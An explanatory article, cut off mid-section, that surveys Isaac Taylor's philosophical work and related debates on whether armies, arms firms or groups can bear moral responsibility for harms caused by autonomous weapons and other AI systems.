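# Isaac Taylor on responsibility gaps and autonomous weapons

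## Who is Isaac Taylor, and what is a responsibility gap?

Isaac Taylor is a political philosopher at Stockholm University who studies moral responsibility for the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. Much of this work concerns responsibility gaps, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody can properly bear moral responsibility for it. In the abstract for a talk at Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Taylor noted that some people find such gaps troubling when AI makes high-stakes decisions. The worry is strongest in war, where some philosophers hold that an army may not use a weapon if no person can answer for the deaths it causes.

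### Career and writings

Taylor earned a doctorate in politics at Oxford (2010–2015), then held postdoctoral posts at Goethe University Frankfurt and spent a year at the University of Colorado Boulder. According to Stockholm University's page *Isaac Taylor*, Taylor was a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London in 2019–2020, working with British public bodies on the ethics of emerging military technologies. Taylor joined the Stockholm philosophy department in 2020 and became a Reader, a senior academic rank, in 2025.

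Taylor's early publications are mostly about terrorism and war. They include the book *The Ethics of Counterterrorism* (2018) and papers on private military contractors and on just war theory, the body of moral principles on when and how to fight wars. Taylor turned to AI in a 2021 paper, arguing that armies, arms firms and the military-industrial complex could bear responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. A 2023 paper discusses the limits of AI in criminal sentencing. In 2024 Taylor concluded that collective responsibility is of limited use for AI in general. Taylor also wrote a paper on the limits of explainable AI.

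In two 2025 papers, Taylor extends this work to AI that represents people or speaks. "Representative Robots" examines whether AI systems can act in our name, and the other paper concerns what Taylor calls the "speech act gap". Löhr (2025) uses a similar phrase in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that chatbots open a new kind of responsibility gap because statements, promises and orders always create commitments. Taylor's 2025 CV on Stockholm University's website lists a book manuscript in progress, *The Responsibility Gap*, but the university's list of Taylor's monographs does not include it.

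### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, brought the phrase "responsibility gap" into the debate about machines. The Irish Times (2023) quoted the lecturer John Danaher describing its source as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", though by then ChatGPT and similar tools had stirred debate about its subject.

In that article, *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not explode in normal use. By specifying what a device will do in normal operation, a manufacturer gives the operator control of it, and therefore responsibility for it.

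Sometimes nobody is responsible, and people accept this. Matthias imagines a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and absorbs the cost.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. After each stretch of terrain, its software stores a video image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose a route. The vehicle falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice that led to the fall depended on data the vehicle gathered only after it reached Mars.

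Another example is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but still be unable to predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because systems that learn by trial and error must make errors to learn.

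Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. The argument is strongest for particular events, such as a machine falling into a hole or a lift making someone miss a meeting. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling that type of lift without properly warning of the dangers. Later critics have built on a similar idea.

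### Control, knowledge and hard cases

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if two conditions are met. The control condition is that the person had enough power to influence the outcome. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the relevant facts. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a 2025 paper on medicine, gives an example of how AI might undermine both. A system diagnoses cancer, and the doctor doesn't know how it reached the diagnosis or how anyone could have prevented a mistake.

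In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the two conditions a red herring in this debate, because evidence from the cognitive sciences shows that people have very similar trouble knowing and controlling what they do. This makes AI look less unusual, but it doesn't establish that anyone is to blame when a machine errs.

In many cases where AI is involved in harm, it is clear who is to blame. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates these easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, the case is easy because a person used the weapon as a tool for a crime. A responsibility gap can arise only in hard cases, where the system causes harm although no human acted maliciously or carelessly.

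Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person picks its targets. According to Oimann, experts broadly agreed until recently that no weapon could select and attack people on its own in a changing environment, but a UN panel then reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. Another philosopher, Seumas Miller, dates the episode to 2020.

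Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes a case that becomes hard once some details about testing and care are added. An army buys an armed drone that selects its own targets. The makers have tested it properly and disclosed how often it errs. A commander lawfully orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. A column of enemy soldiers in the region has signalled that it wants to surrender, but the drone's software classifies the soldiers as legitimate targets, and the drone bombs them. A human pilot who chose to bomb them would normally be responsible, but here there was no pilot, and everyone involved took due care.

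### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

The best-known argument that such killings leave a gap comes from an earlier paper, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow also imagined an attack on surrendering soldiers, but in his version the weapon bombs them deliberately rather than by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He then considers who might be held responsible and rules out each candidate in turn.

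Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can do things its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility, but Sparrow argues that once a weapon is autonomous enough, it becomes unfair to blame the commander for what it does. A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same may hold for an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, though, the commander's orders influence the attack but don't determine it.

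The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a machine can be morally responsible only if it can be punished. People could imprison or destroy a robot, but this would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. One that could would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives.

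Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. Yet children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects the same problem with autonomous weapons, which would act too independently for their users to be responsible but would lack the autonomy needed to be responsible themselves. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid this problem for a time, but Sparrow expects military pressure to weaken this requirement, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon.

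It is unclear how much of this applies to the drone that misclassifies surrendering soldiers. If the drone is only an imperfect instrument, the commander is still responsible, by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery. Arguing for a gap requires the stronger claim that the drone chose its target in a sense that displaces the officer's choice. Oimann finds the same disagreement across the literature. Authors who liken LAWS to conventional weapons mostly deny that there is a gap, while those who see a gap tend to liken LAWS to human soldiers, who have some discretion in how they carry out an order.

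### Why a gap would matter in war

Even if LAWS create responsibility gaps, an argument that using them is wrong needs a further premise. Sparrow takes one from jus in bello, the part of just war theory on conduct in war. The premise is that someone must be able to bear responsibility for the deaths of enemies in a just war, and for civilian deaths in particular.

Sparrow bases this mainly on respect. At a minimum, combatants owe it to their enemies that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill them; otherwise, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Grieving relatives also have a claim to know who was responsible for the death and the reasons for it. A more practical consideration is that jus in bello requires combatants to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets, and nobody can apply or enforce that rule without knowing whose conduct it governs.

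If the premise holds, an army that uses LAWS commits one of two injustices. Either nobody is responsible, which wrongs the people the weapons kill, or the commanding officer is held responsible for things the officer could not control. Sparrow concludes that deploying them is unethical.

Sparrow allows for accidents. The premise rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, so one freak error by an otherwise well-understood drone would not be enough. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Oimann reports, rely more heavily on accidents. They compare LAWS to a bridge that collapses in a storm so rare that its builders were right not to plan for it. They argue that if everyone met the required standard of reliability, the deaths are an accident and nobody is responsible. This argument seems weaker for weapons than for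 bridges, because the drone had been ordered to find and bomb people, while bridges are not built to kill.

### Himmelreich's reply

Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem and that responsibility requires control, but disputes that the commander lacks control. On Himmelreich's definition, the commander has control over an outcome if the commander can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order and does not occur otherwise.

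The commander controls a broad outcome, that the drone goes out and bombs either some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. By controlling it, the commander controls whether there is a risk of wrongful killing in the first place. The commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in some similar situations the drone would have bombed someone else or nobody.

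Himmelreich argues that this is enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, but not which, and is still plainly responsible. Since the killer has evil intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame but must still answer for the decision by explaining it and perhaps apologising.

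This reply leads to a slightly odd conclusion about the drone. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: that the commander does not control the bombing of these soldiers, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for the bombing. Himmelreich rejects the last claim, holding that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. Other philosophers keep the last claim by using a weaker notion of control, or by denying that responsibility requires control at all.

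An opponent could appeal to the epistemic condition and say that the commander could not have foreseen the attack. Himmelreich thinks this is unlikely to work. Everyone knows that weapons and soldiers sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test new weapons and brief commanders on how often they fail. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also treats foresight as the central issue, noting that international humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. A commander who sent out a drone with no idea of its error rate would be careless, and it would no longer be hard to say who was responsible.

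*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar result more simply, arguing that the control condition holds because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. Himmelreich's broader outcome is close to this, since controlling whether the drone "bombs some targets or none" is little more than controlling whether it flies. However, *The Start Button Problem* also treats the commander as open to blame. Control is only part of what grounds responsibility, and Himmelreich more carefully leaves open when a commander would be blameworthy as well as answerable.

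In the case of the surrendering soldiers, the commander can tell the relatives why the army accepted a risk of such deaths, which gives them part of what Sparrow says they are owed. But the commander was not careless, so it is hard to see what he or she could be blamed for. Himmelreich also sets aside the fact that a commander acts within a military organisation, where many people make decisions together, and lists the difference this makes as an open question.

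## Can armies and arms companies be responsible for what autonomous weapons do?

In "Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?" (2021), Taylor looks beyond the commander to the organisations that build, buy and use autonomous weapons. Taylor accepts that individuals can sometimes be responsible for what LAWS do, but denies that they always will be. For the remaining cases, Taylor turns to group agents, which are organised bodies, such as companies and armies, that can form judgements and act on them in their own right. Taylor also considers the military-industrial complex as a whole, the network of armed forces, government bodies and arms companies that develops, buys and uses weapons.

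Taylor argues that assigning responsibilities to these bodies may close the responsibility gap, or at least reduce its bad effects. Closing the gap would require one of them to be properly responsible for the deaths. Even if none was, an arms company, for instance, might reduce the bad effects by compensating the victims' families and fixing the fault. Oimann cites Taylor's paper when distinguishing responsibility gaps from "remedial gaps", which concern only how to put a bad situation right.

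### Why philosophers treat some organisations as agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that saying a company wants higher profits or an army intends to take a town is more than shorthand for what the managers or generals want. His reason is that social scientists cannot explain how firms and states behave without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model the firm as a single decision-maker, and scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List holds that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires it to have a certain property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields.

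List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. An army plausibly meets these conditions, since it has intelligence assessments, military objectives and the means to pursue them.

A sceptic could reply that the army's judgements are still just its members' judgements added together. Philosophers often answer with an example from Philip Pettit, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, also discusses. A three-member committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay in order to fund a safety measure. Under its rules, the firm cuts pay if and only if a majority says yes on each of three separate issues. Suppose the issues and votes are as follows:

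| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can staff afford the cut? | Member's own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Against, 3–0 |

Every condition passes the vote, so the firm cuts pay. Yet each member thinks that one of the conditions isn't met and so opposes the cut. If they had voted on the cut directly, they would have rejected it unanimously. No member agrees with the committee's verdict, which therefore depends on the voting procedure as well as on the members' opinions.

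Employees who feel wronged by the cut may then struggle to find anyone to blame, because each member can point to a sensible and consistent set of votes. Pettit proposes holding the group itself responsible.

The same thing could happen when an army buys a weapon. Suppose, in an example that is not Taylor's, that a board approves a drone if majorities agree that it recognises targets well enough, that commanders can confine it to a suitable area, and that the military need is great enough. If the votes follow the same pattern, the army adopts the drone even though every board member thinks it should not.

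The committee example is better evidence that groups have judgements of their own than that their members are blameless. The members could see from the table that the rule was about to produce a result they all opposed, and they could have asked for another vote. The claim that members are blameless is more believable in a large organisation, because the people who settle each issue may never meet.

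### Could an army be at fault when nobody in it is?

To deserve blame, an army must be a moral agent, which List points out takes more than the ability to pursue goals. It would presumably need some way of recognising moral reasons and acting on them. Many armies have one, since they employ lawyers and can call off attacks that would kill too many civilians.

To be responsible, the army would also need enough control and knowledge. An army controls more than any of its officers do. It sets the testing standards, decides where officers may use the drone, and can withdraw every drone of that type after one failure. It can also collect error reports from hundreds of missions, while a commander may see only a few. An army could therefore meet the control and epistemic conditions even if none of its members did. Galliott and Forge attribute a contrary view to Matthias and Sparrow, that no individual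 or group has sufficient control of these machines. If that view is right, the army cannot be responsible any more than the commander can.

An army might still have done nothing wrong in a hard case, where all its people behaved well. Da Silva quotes another of Pettit's examples, a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was "extremely sloppy", with poor routines for checking and management. But the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault, and imposed no penalty that seemed adequate.

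A similar failure could have led to the bombing of the surrendering soldiers. Suppose the testers assumed that commanders would keep the drone away from troops likely to surrender, while the commanders assumed that the testers had checked how it handled surrender. Each assumption might be reasonable for someone in that job. The army would then have failed to make sure anyone dealt with the problem, and it could deserve blame for this even if none of its members did.

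On this reconstruction, Taylor's appeal to group responsibility closes the gap in some hard cases but not others. If the army had good procedures and tested how the weapon handled surrender, but a rare error still occurred, it would be in much the same position as Himmelreich's commander, who must answer for taking the risk but may not deserve blame.

It is also unclear how often armies would accept this responsibility in practice. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. People chose the target, so the strike did not involve LAWS. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but announced in December that it would punish none of the military personnel involved. The army as an institution had answered for the deaths in a limited way, which relatives might understandably find insufficient.

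### Can the whole military-industrial complex be responsible?

Armies and arms companies have command structures and boards that make decisions for them, but the military-industrial complex has no such body. Its members also often want different things, since companies compete for the same contracts and governments want to pay less for them.

On List's account, the military-industrial complex is probably not an agent. A random collection of pedestrians is not an agent, because treating it as one would explain nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They coordinate and may share intentions, but the individuals are still the ones who act. The complex looks more like the villagers than like a firm. The separate aims of companies, ministries and armed services seem to explain well enough why countries keep buying certain weapons, without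 ascribing aims to the complex itself.

Taylor may agree. Oimann's survey cites the 2021 paper as an example of the view that groups are "nonagential". But Taylor also relies on group agents within the complex, so he most likely means that the armies and companies are agents and the complex as a whole is not. This is an inference from how the paper's claims fit together.

If the complex is not an agent, it is hard to see what blaming it could achieve. When we blame a person, we usually want them to recognise the wrong, apologise and behave differently. A network with no way of making decisions can do none of this. Blame might still push the organisations in the network to agree on common testing standards or set up a joint fund for victims. If they created a body to run these, future victims would have someone to hold to account. This would reduce the harm caused by a gap but would not close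 it.

Blaming the complex also carries a risk, because each company and ministry can then blame the others. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2022) describes teaching military ethics to officers and to midshipmen awaiting their commissions, who learn to take responsibility for preventing atrocities. Smith has also seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics, which indirectly influence what equipment the military buys. The simulations include no civilians. An officer may later go into battle with weapons chosen partly on this basis, so it seems wrong to blame only the officer if civilians die. But we don't need to blame the whole complex either, because we can name the consultants who built the simulations and the officials who relied on them.

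### Does the number of people matter?

Oimann raises a different objection, that Taylor and another philosopher, Roos de Jong, confuse responsibility gaps with the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome to which many people contributed. On Oimann's reading, they suggest that responsibility gaps arise or grow because so many people are involved in making and using a weapon.

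Oimann argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, so adding people does not leave less for everyone else. If five people agree to poison a well, each is as guilty as someone who did it alone. The US admiral Hyman Rickover made a similar point in 1961 testimony when he said that a person can delegate responsibility and still have it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* uses this testimony as an epigraph. Oimann adds that in ordinary cases of many hands the group is still a responsible agent, whereas a true responsibility gap has no responsible agent.

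Oimann is right that numbers alone don't create a gap. Da Silva uses the pay-cut committee, which has only three members, to show that gaps can arise without many people. But large organisations usually divide up knowledge and power as well as work. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses a report on systemic wrongdoing in which many individuals may have had only limited responsibility, because their contributions were small, the system put them under pressure, and some did not fully understand the situation. An engineer who labels training images for a drone might have all of these excuses. If Taylor's point is that making weapons in this way leaves few people with enough control or knowledge, Oimann's objection doesn't refute it.

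An inventor might design, build and launch a learning drone alone, taking every reasonable precaution, and the drone might still bomb someone it should not have. With only one person involved, there is no problem of many hands, but Matthias's puzzle about control remains. This supports Oimann's view that the two problems are distinct. It also shows a limit to Taylor's solution, since there is no group to take over the responsibility. The limit may not matter much in practice, because armies buy their weapons from large organisations.

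*Uncovering the gap* (2025) rejects the distinction and argues that the AI responsibility gap always reduces to one of two older problems. Either it is a case of many hands, or we must stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that collectives can be responsible.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Oimann notes that those who believe in the gap define it narrowly, to mean that individual users cannot be held morally responsible for what LAWS have done. On that definition, blaming an army could never close the gap, even if the army deserved the blame. But Sparrow's argument against LAWS rests only on the requirement that someone can be responsible for deaths in war. If an army counts as someone, Taylor can answer Sparrow even if individual users cannot be held responsible.

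### Smith's alternative

Smith also wants to shift the focus away from individuals. Smith thinks institutions should assign responsibility much as they distribute income and other goods, by asking what would be fair and effective rather than whether an organisation is an agent or who deserves blame.

One of Smith's reasons is that it would be unfair to expect individuals to prevent every error. Smith imagines a commander whose human team works with a drone to clear a building. The drone enters a room first, classifies the person inside as a combatant in a split second, and kills them. It uses radar and laser sensors that the commander can't easily interpret, and it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Smith also argues that drones will change what soldiers perceive and think they can do, so the institutions that choose the drones partly shape the soldiers' decisions. A further reason is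 that some values in war, such as legitimate authority and reliable protection for civilians, depend on institutions, not just on the virtue of individual soldiers.

Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people to account. After a wrongful killing, the company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career might suffer. Others could be criminally liable, and others still could face public condemnation.

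Smith uses the political philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance to decide who should bear which consequences. People must choose the rules without knowing what position they will hold, because someone who knew they would be a general or an executive might protect generals and executives. Someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant would want contractors, civilian leaders and the officials in charge of training to share the consequences, which would give them a reason to provide reliable weapons. But nobody would accept rules that spared the lieutenant all consequences, because they might end up having to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

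Smith's proposal avoids the difficulty about the military-industrial complex because it can distribute accountability across a network without claiming that the network is an agent. It also gives armies something practical to do. Its weakness is that a fair system of penalties may not identify anyone who deserves blame. Oimann objects to legal and practical solutions generally on this ground, since they can settle who is liable but leave victims with no one they can properly resent. Smith could reply that in war, responsibility just is whatever people would agree to under fair conditions. That would close the gap partly by changing what we mean by responsibility, and Sparrow would probably not accept the change. Damaging an officer's career over something the officer could not control is close to one of the injustices that Sparrow wanted to avoid.

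### What this means for the ethics of war

Taylor concludes that if responsibility gaps are a moral barrier to developing and using LAWS, and if groups can fill those gaps, then using LAWS may be permissible in more cases than it would otherwise be. This does not show that LAWS are permissible in general, since someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose them on other grounds. The argument also gives people who never thought responsibility gaps were a barrier no reason to change their minds about LAWS.

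Many of those objections concern the rules of jus in bello, which include distinction, proportionality and necessity. Distinction requires attackers to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. Necessity forbids more force than a legitimate military aim requires. According to Oimann, critics fear that LAWS will be unable to distinguish combatants from civilians or weigh military advantage against damage, because these judgements depend heavily on context and are hard to express in numbers.

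Distinction is especially difficult when fighters don't wear uniforms, because a machine must then infer from someone's behaviour or role whether they are taking part in the fighting. This is much harder than shooting down rockets, which look alike and tend to come from the same direction. Holding an army responsible would make its drones better at this only by giving the army a reason to test them more carefully. A drone that bombs surrendering soldiers has attacked people it should have spared, even if the army accepts full blame.

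A drone that distinguished targets better than any human pilot would still make mistakes, and it could be unclear who was responsible for them. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of LAWS, lists accountability gaps separately from compliance with just war principles and from moral qualms about letting machines kill people. In his 2021 argument, Taylor addresses only accountability gaps.

Taylor's other writings on war include a 2022 paper with Elisabeth Forster defending minimalism in the ethics of war and peace. Stockholm University's list of Taylor's publications includes no separate paper applying the full set of just-war principles to LAWS.

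## Does collective responsibility close the gap for AI in general?

In "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Taylor moves from weapons to any AI system that makes high-stakes decisions. Some philosophers and practitioners had argued that a group can be responsible for what such a system does even if no individual is, and that we therefore have less to fear from AI than it might seem. Taylor had defended a version of this idea for autonomous weapons in 2021. In the 2024 paper, Taylor tests the idea against existing philosophical models of collective responsibility and finds that it is of limited use.

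Taylor poses a dilemma for models of collective responsibility. Some don't apply to AI, because the people who build and use it don't meet the models' conditions. Others may apply, but the resulting responsibility is not enough to remove the problems that people associate with having nobody responsible. To escape the dilemma, a model would have to fit the people involved and also give victims and society what they lack when nobody is responsible.

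### What is lost when nobody is responsible

Sparrow argued that when there is a responsibility gap in war, the army fails to respect the people it kills, and nobody answers to their relatives for the deaths. Victims may also have no proper target for their anger, and developers may take less care if they expect never to answer for a mistake.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a survey by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that separates kinds of responsibility gap. In a culpability gap, we can't justly blame anyone or hold anyone legally liable. In a moral accountability gap, people struggle to trace and explain how a harm came about because the AI system is so complex.

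Organisations can fill gaps in accountability more easily than gaps in culpability. After the drone bombs the surrendering soldiers, the army can investigate, publish its findings, pay the families and withdraw the drone. But if a court fines the army, taxpayers pay, and the general who apologises may have had nothing to do with the strike. The relatives would have an explanation and some money, but no person whose conduct they could fairly resent. So even if the group is responsible, one of the main problems with a responsibility gap could remain.

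### Responsibility shared among individuals

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2020) points out that collective responsibility can mean either that several individuals each bear responsibility or that an organisation or community bears it as a single agent. We can apply Taylor's dilemma to both meanings, using the surrendering soldiers as the test case.

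Miller defends an account of the first kind and applies it to LAWS. His example is a drone strike with a human crew. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up images, analysts judge that the soldier was right, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each acts intentionally, believing that their actions will together achieve an end they all share, and each has that end only because the others do. On this account, each is responsible for his or her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

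The people who sent out the autonomous drone also shared the end of destroying enemy forces in the region, but none of them wanted to kill soldiers who were surrendering. Software has taken over the work of the analysts and the operator, and Miller argues that machines can't take part in joint actions because they can't share an end with others as people do. The humans' joint action was to build the drone and send it out. We need a further principle to make them responsible for the bombing as well.

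Miller argues that if politicians or commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable, they are morally responsible for any unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. He connects this to the precautionary principle, under which people should be careful with a technology whose harms they don't yet understand.

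If the people behind the drone ignored this principle, they were careless, and the case is not a hard one. If they followed it, they may still be jointly responsible for the deaths, but Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. Taylor could accept all this and reply that the relatives still have nobody to blame.

Another of Miller's proposals seems more promising to me in practice, though it works in advance of any harm. Institutions can redesign people's roles to include responsibilities that nobody had before. An army might, for example, make one officer responsible for checking whether anyone in the area has tried to surrender, and for calling the drone back if so. An officer who neglected this would be to blame. He also thinks armies should ban weapons that no human can override after launch, which would keep such an officer able to act. These changes would make hard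 cases rarer, but they wouldn't help if the officer checked properly and the drone still bombed the wrong people.

### Responsibility held by the group itself

On the other kind of account, the organisation is responsible in its own right, as Taylor argued in 2021 about armies and arms companies. This works best when one organisation controls most of what matters, as an army does with its drones.

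Much of AI involves several organisations. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic system that a small company built on another company's model, using images from a dozen other hospitals, and the system misses a tumour. Each organisation may be an agent, but the collection, like the military-industrial complex, probably isn't. If each organisation took reasonable care over its own part, and the error arose from how the parts fitted together, there may be no group agent that meets the conditions for responsibility.

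Coeckelbergh raises the possibility that if an AI system is biased because the English language contains the same bias, the whole community of English speakers, past and present, is responsible. He recognises that talk of collective responsibility is controversial. Even if the idea makes sense, a job applicant rejected by such a system can't get an explanation or an apology from all English speakers. Responsibility spread this widely does almost nothing to reduce the problems a responsibility gap causes.

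### Did Taylor change his mind?

Taylor's 2021 and 2024 conclusions are compatible, although they sound quite different. In 2021 Taylor allowed that group responsibility might only reduce the bad effects of the gap for weapons. In 2024 he denied that group responsibility would remove the bad effects of a gap, but it could still reduce them.

The papers also differ in scope. Armies and arms companies are unusually well organised, so someone could think that group responsibility works fairly well for them but badly for AI in general. Taylor quickly reached the more pessimistic conclusion that collective responsibility will be of limited use, which already appears in the abstract for his October 2022 talk at Stockholm University. He may have become more doubtful about armies as well, but the later conclusion doesn't require that.

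### Wood's objection

Nathan Wood (2024) published a short reply to Taylor in the same journal. He praises the philosophy but thinks such discussions need a clearer view of how war and military institutions work. He argues that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, in almost every case one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows from it.

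If this is right, armies rarely have a responsibility gap for collective responsibility to fill. The objection mostly doesn't affect Taylor's claim about other uses of AI, because a hospital or a bank may have nothing like a military chain of command, with a named officer who authorises each use of a system.

Taylor answered in a three-page note, *Responsibility for What?* (2024). Its title suggests a distinction between responsibility for deploying a system and for what it then does. That would be a natural reply, and it is close to Himmelreich's view that the commander is responsible for taking a risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. But Wood already claims that the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for both. The disagreement is therefore about whether people who are responsible for the decision are also responsible for its consequences when nobody could foresee or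 control them in detail.

In a later paper, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues more fully that it does. He claims that people can still control weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, by setting limits beforehand. Using a distinction from Sean Welsh, he argues that humans need to be in the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, but not necessarily in the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

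Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, give it a list of markings that show what it must not attack, and set it to switch off after an hour. Each limit rules out some mistakes, so the weapon's behavior comes closer to what the commander wants. Wood calls a machine used in this way a "will-extending" system.

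He thinks that if the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, the case is like that of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. If the grenade kills civilians, that doesn't show that the soldier lacked control of it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that control requires watching every strike, but it may not settle who is responsible for the surrendering soldiers. Building sites stay where they are, but soldiers can surrender anywhere and at any time, so limits on place and time help less. The army could program the drone not to attack anyone showing a white flag, but the drone might fail to recognise the flag.

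Wood would say that the commander still controls the drone. But he also says that people who use risky tools control the tool and not the outcome, and he concludes that they are still responsible for all the outcomes. He can hold both views only if people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control, provided they knowingly accepted the risk. Some philosophers accept this, but Himmelreich assumed the opposite, as do most people who believe in the gap.

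Wood also acknowledges limits to his argument. He assumes that users are competent and acting in good faith, and he excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, which are exactly the kind of machine that Matthias's original argument for the gap was about. For those machines, Wood comes closer to advising against their use than to claiming that someone is responsible for what they do.

Wood is more worried about AI that only gives advice. Armies increasingly use decision support systems, which sort through intelligence and may recommend targets. A human makes the final decision, but people tend to trust the machine, and its recommendation shapes how they think afterwards. If they simply defer to it, Wood says, they have no meaningful control. He calls such systems "will-offloading", though he thinks good design and training can prevent the problem.

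Outside war, many high-stakes AI systems give this sort of advice, for instance to judges and doctors. So his distinction makes the gap look smaller for some weapons and larger for many of the systems Taylor's 2024 paper is about. We might still blame a doctor for deferring too easily, but that is harder if the system is usually more accurate than the doctor and the hospital has told its staff to follow it.

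### Too many responsible people

A different challenge to Taylor is the view that AI leaves us with too much responsibility. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, many individuals are usually responsible for it, even if none of them did anything wrong.

He bases this on a form of responsibility called strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The standard example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took every precaution, but drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the child's parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer. That answer might just be an acknowledgement that he did his best and failed.

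Kiener's argument for this starts with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach and can't, your reason to take them doesn't disappear. You now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver who has failed to avoid hitting a child should do the next best thing. Walking away and calling it bad luck would disrespect the family, and the driver avoids this by answering to them.

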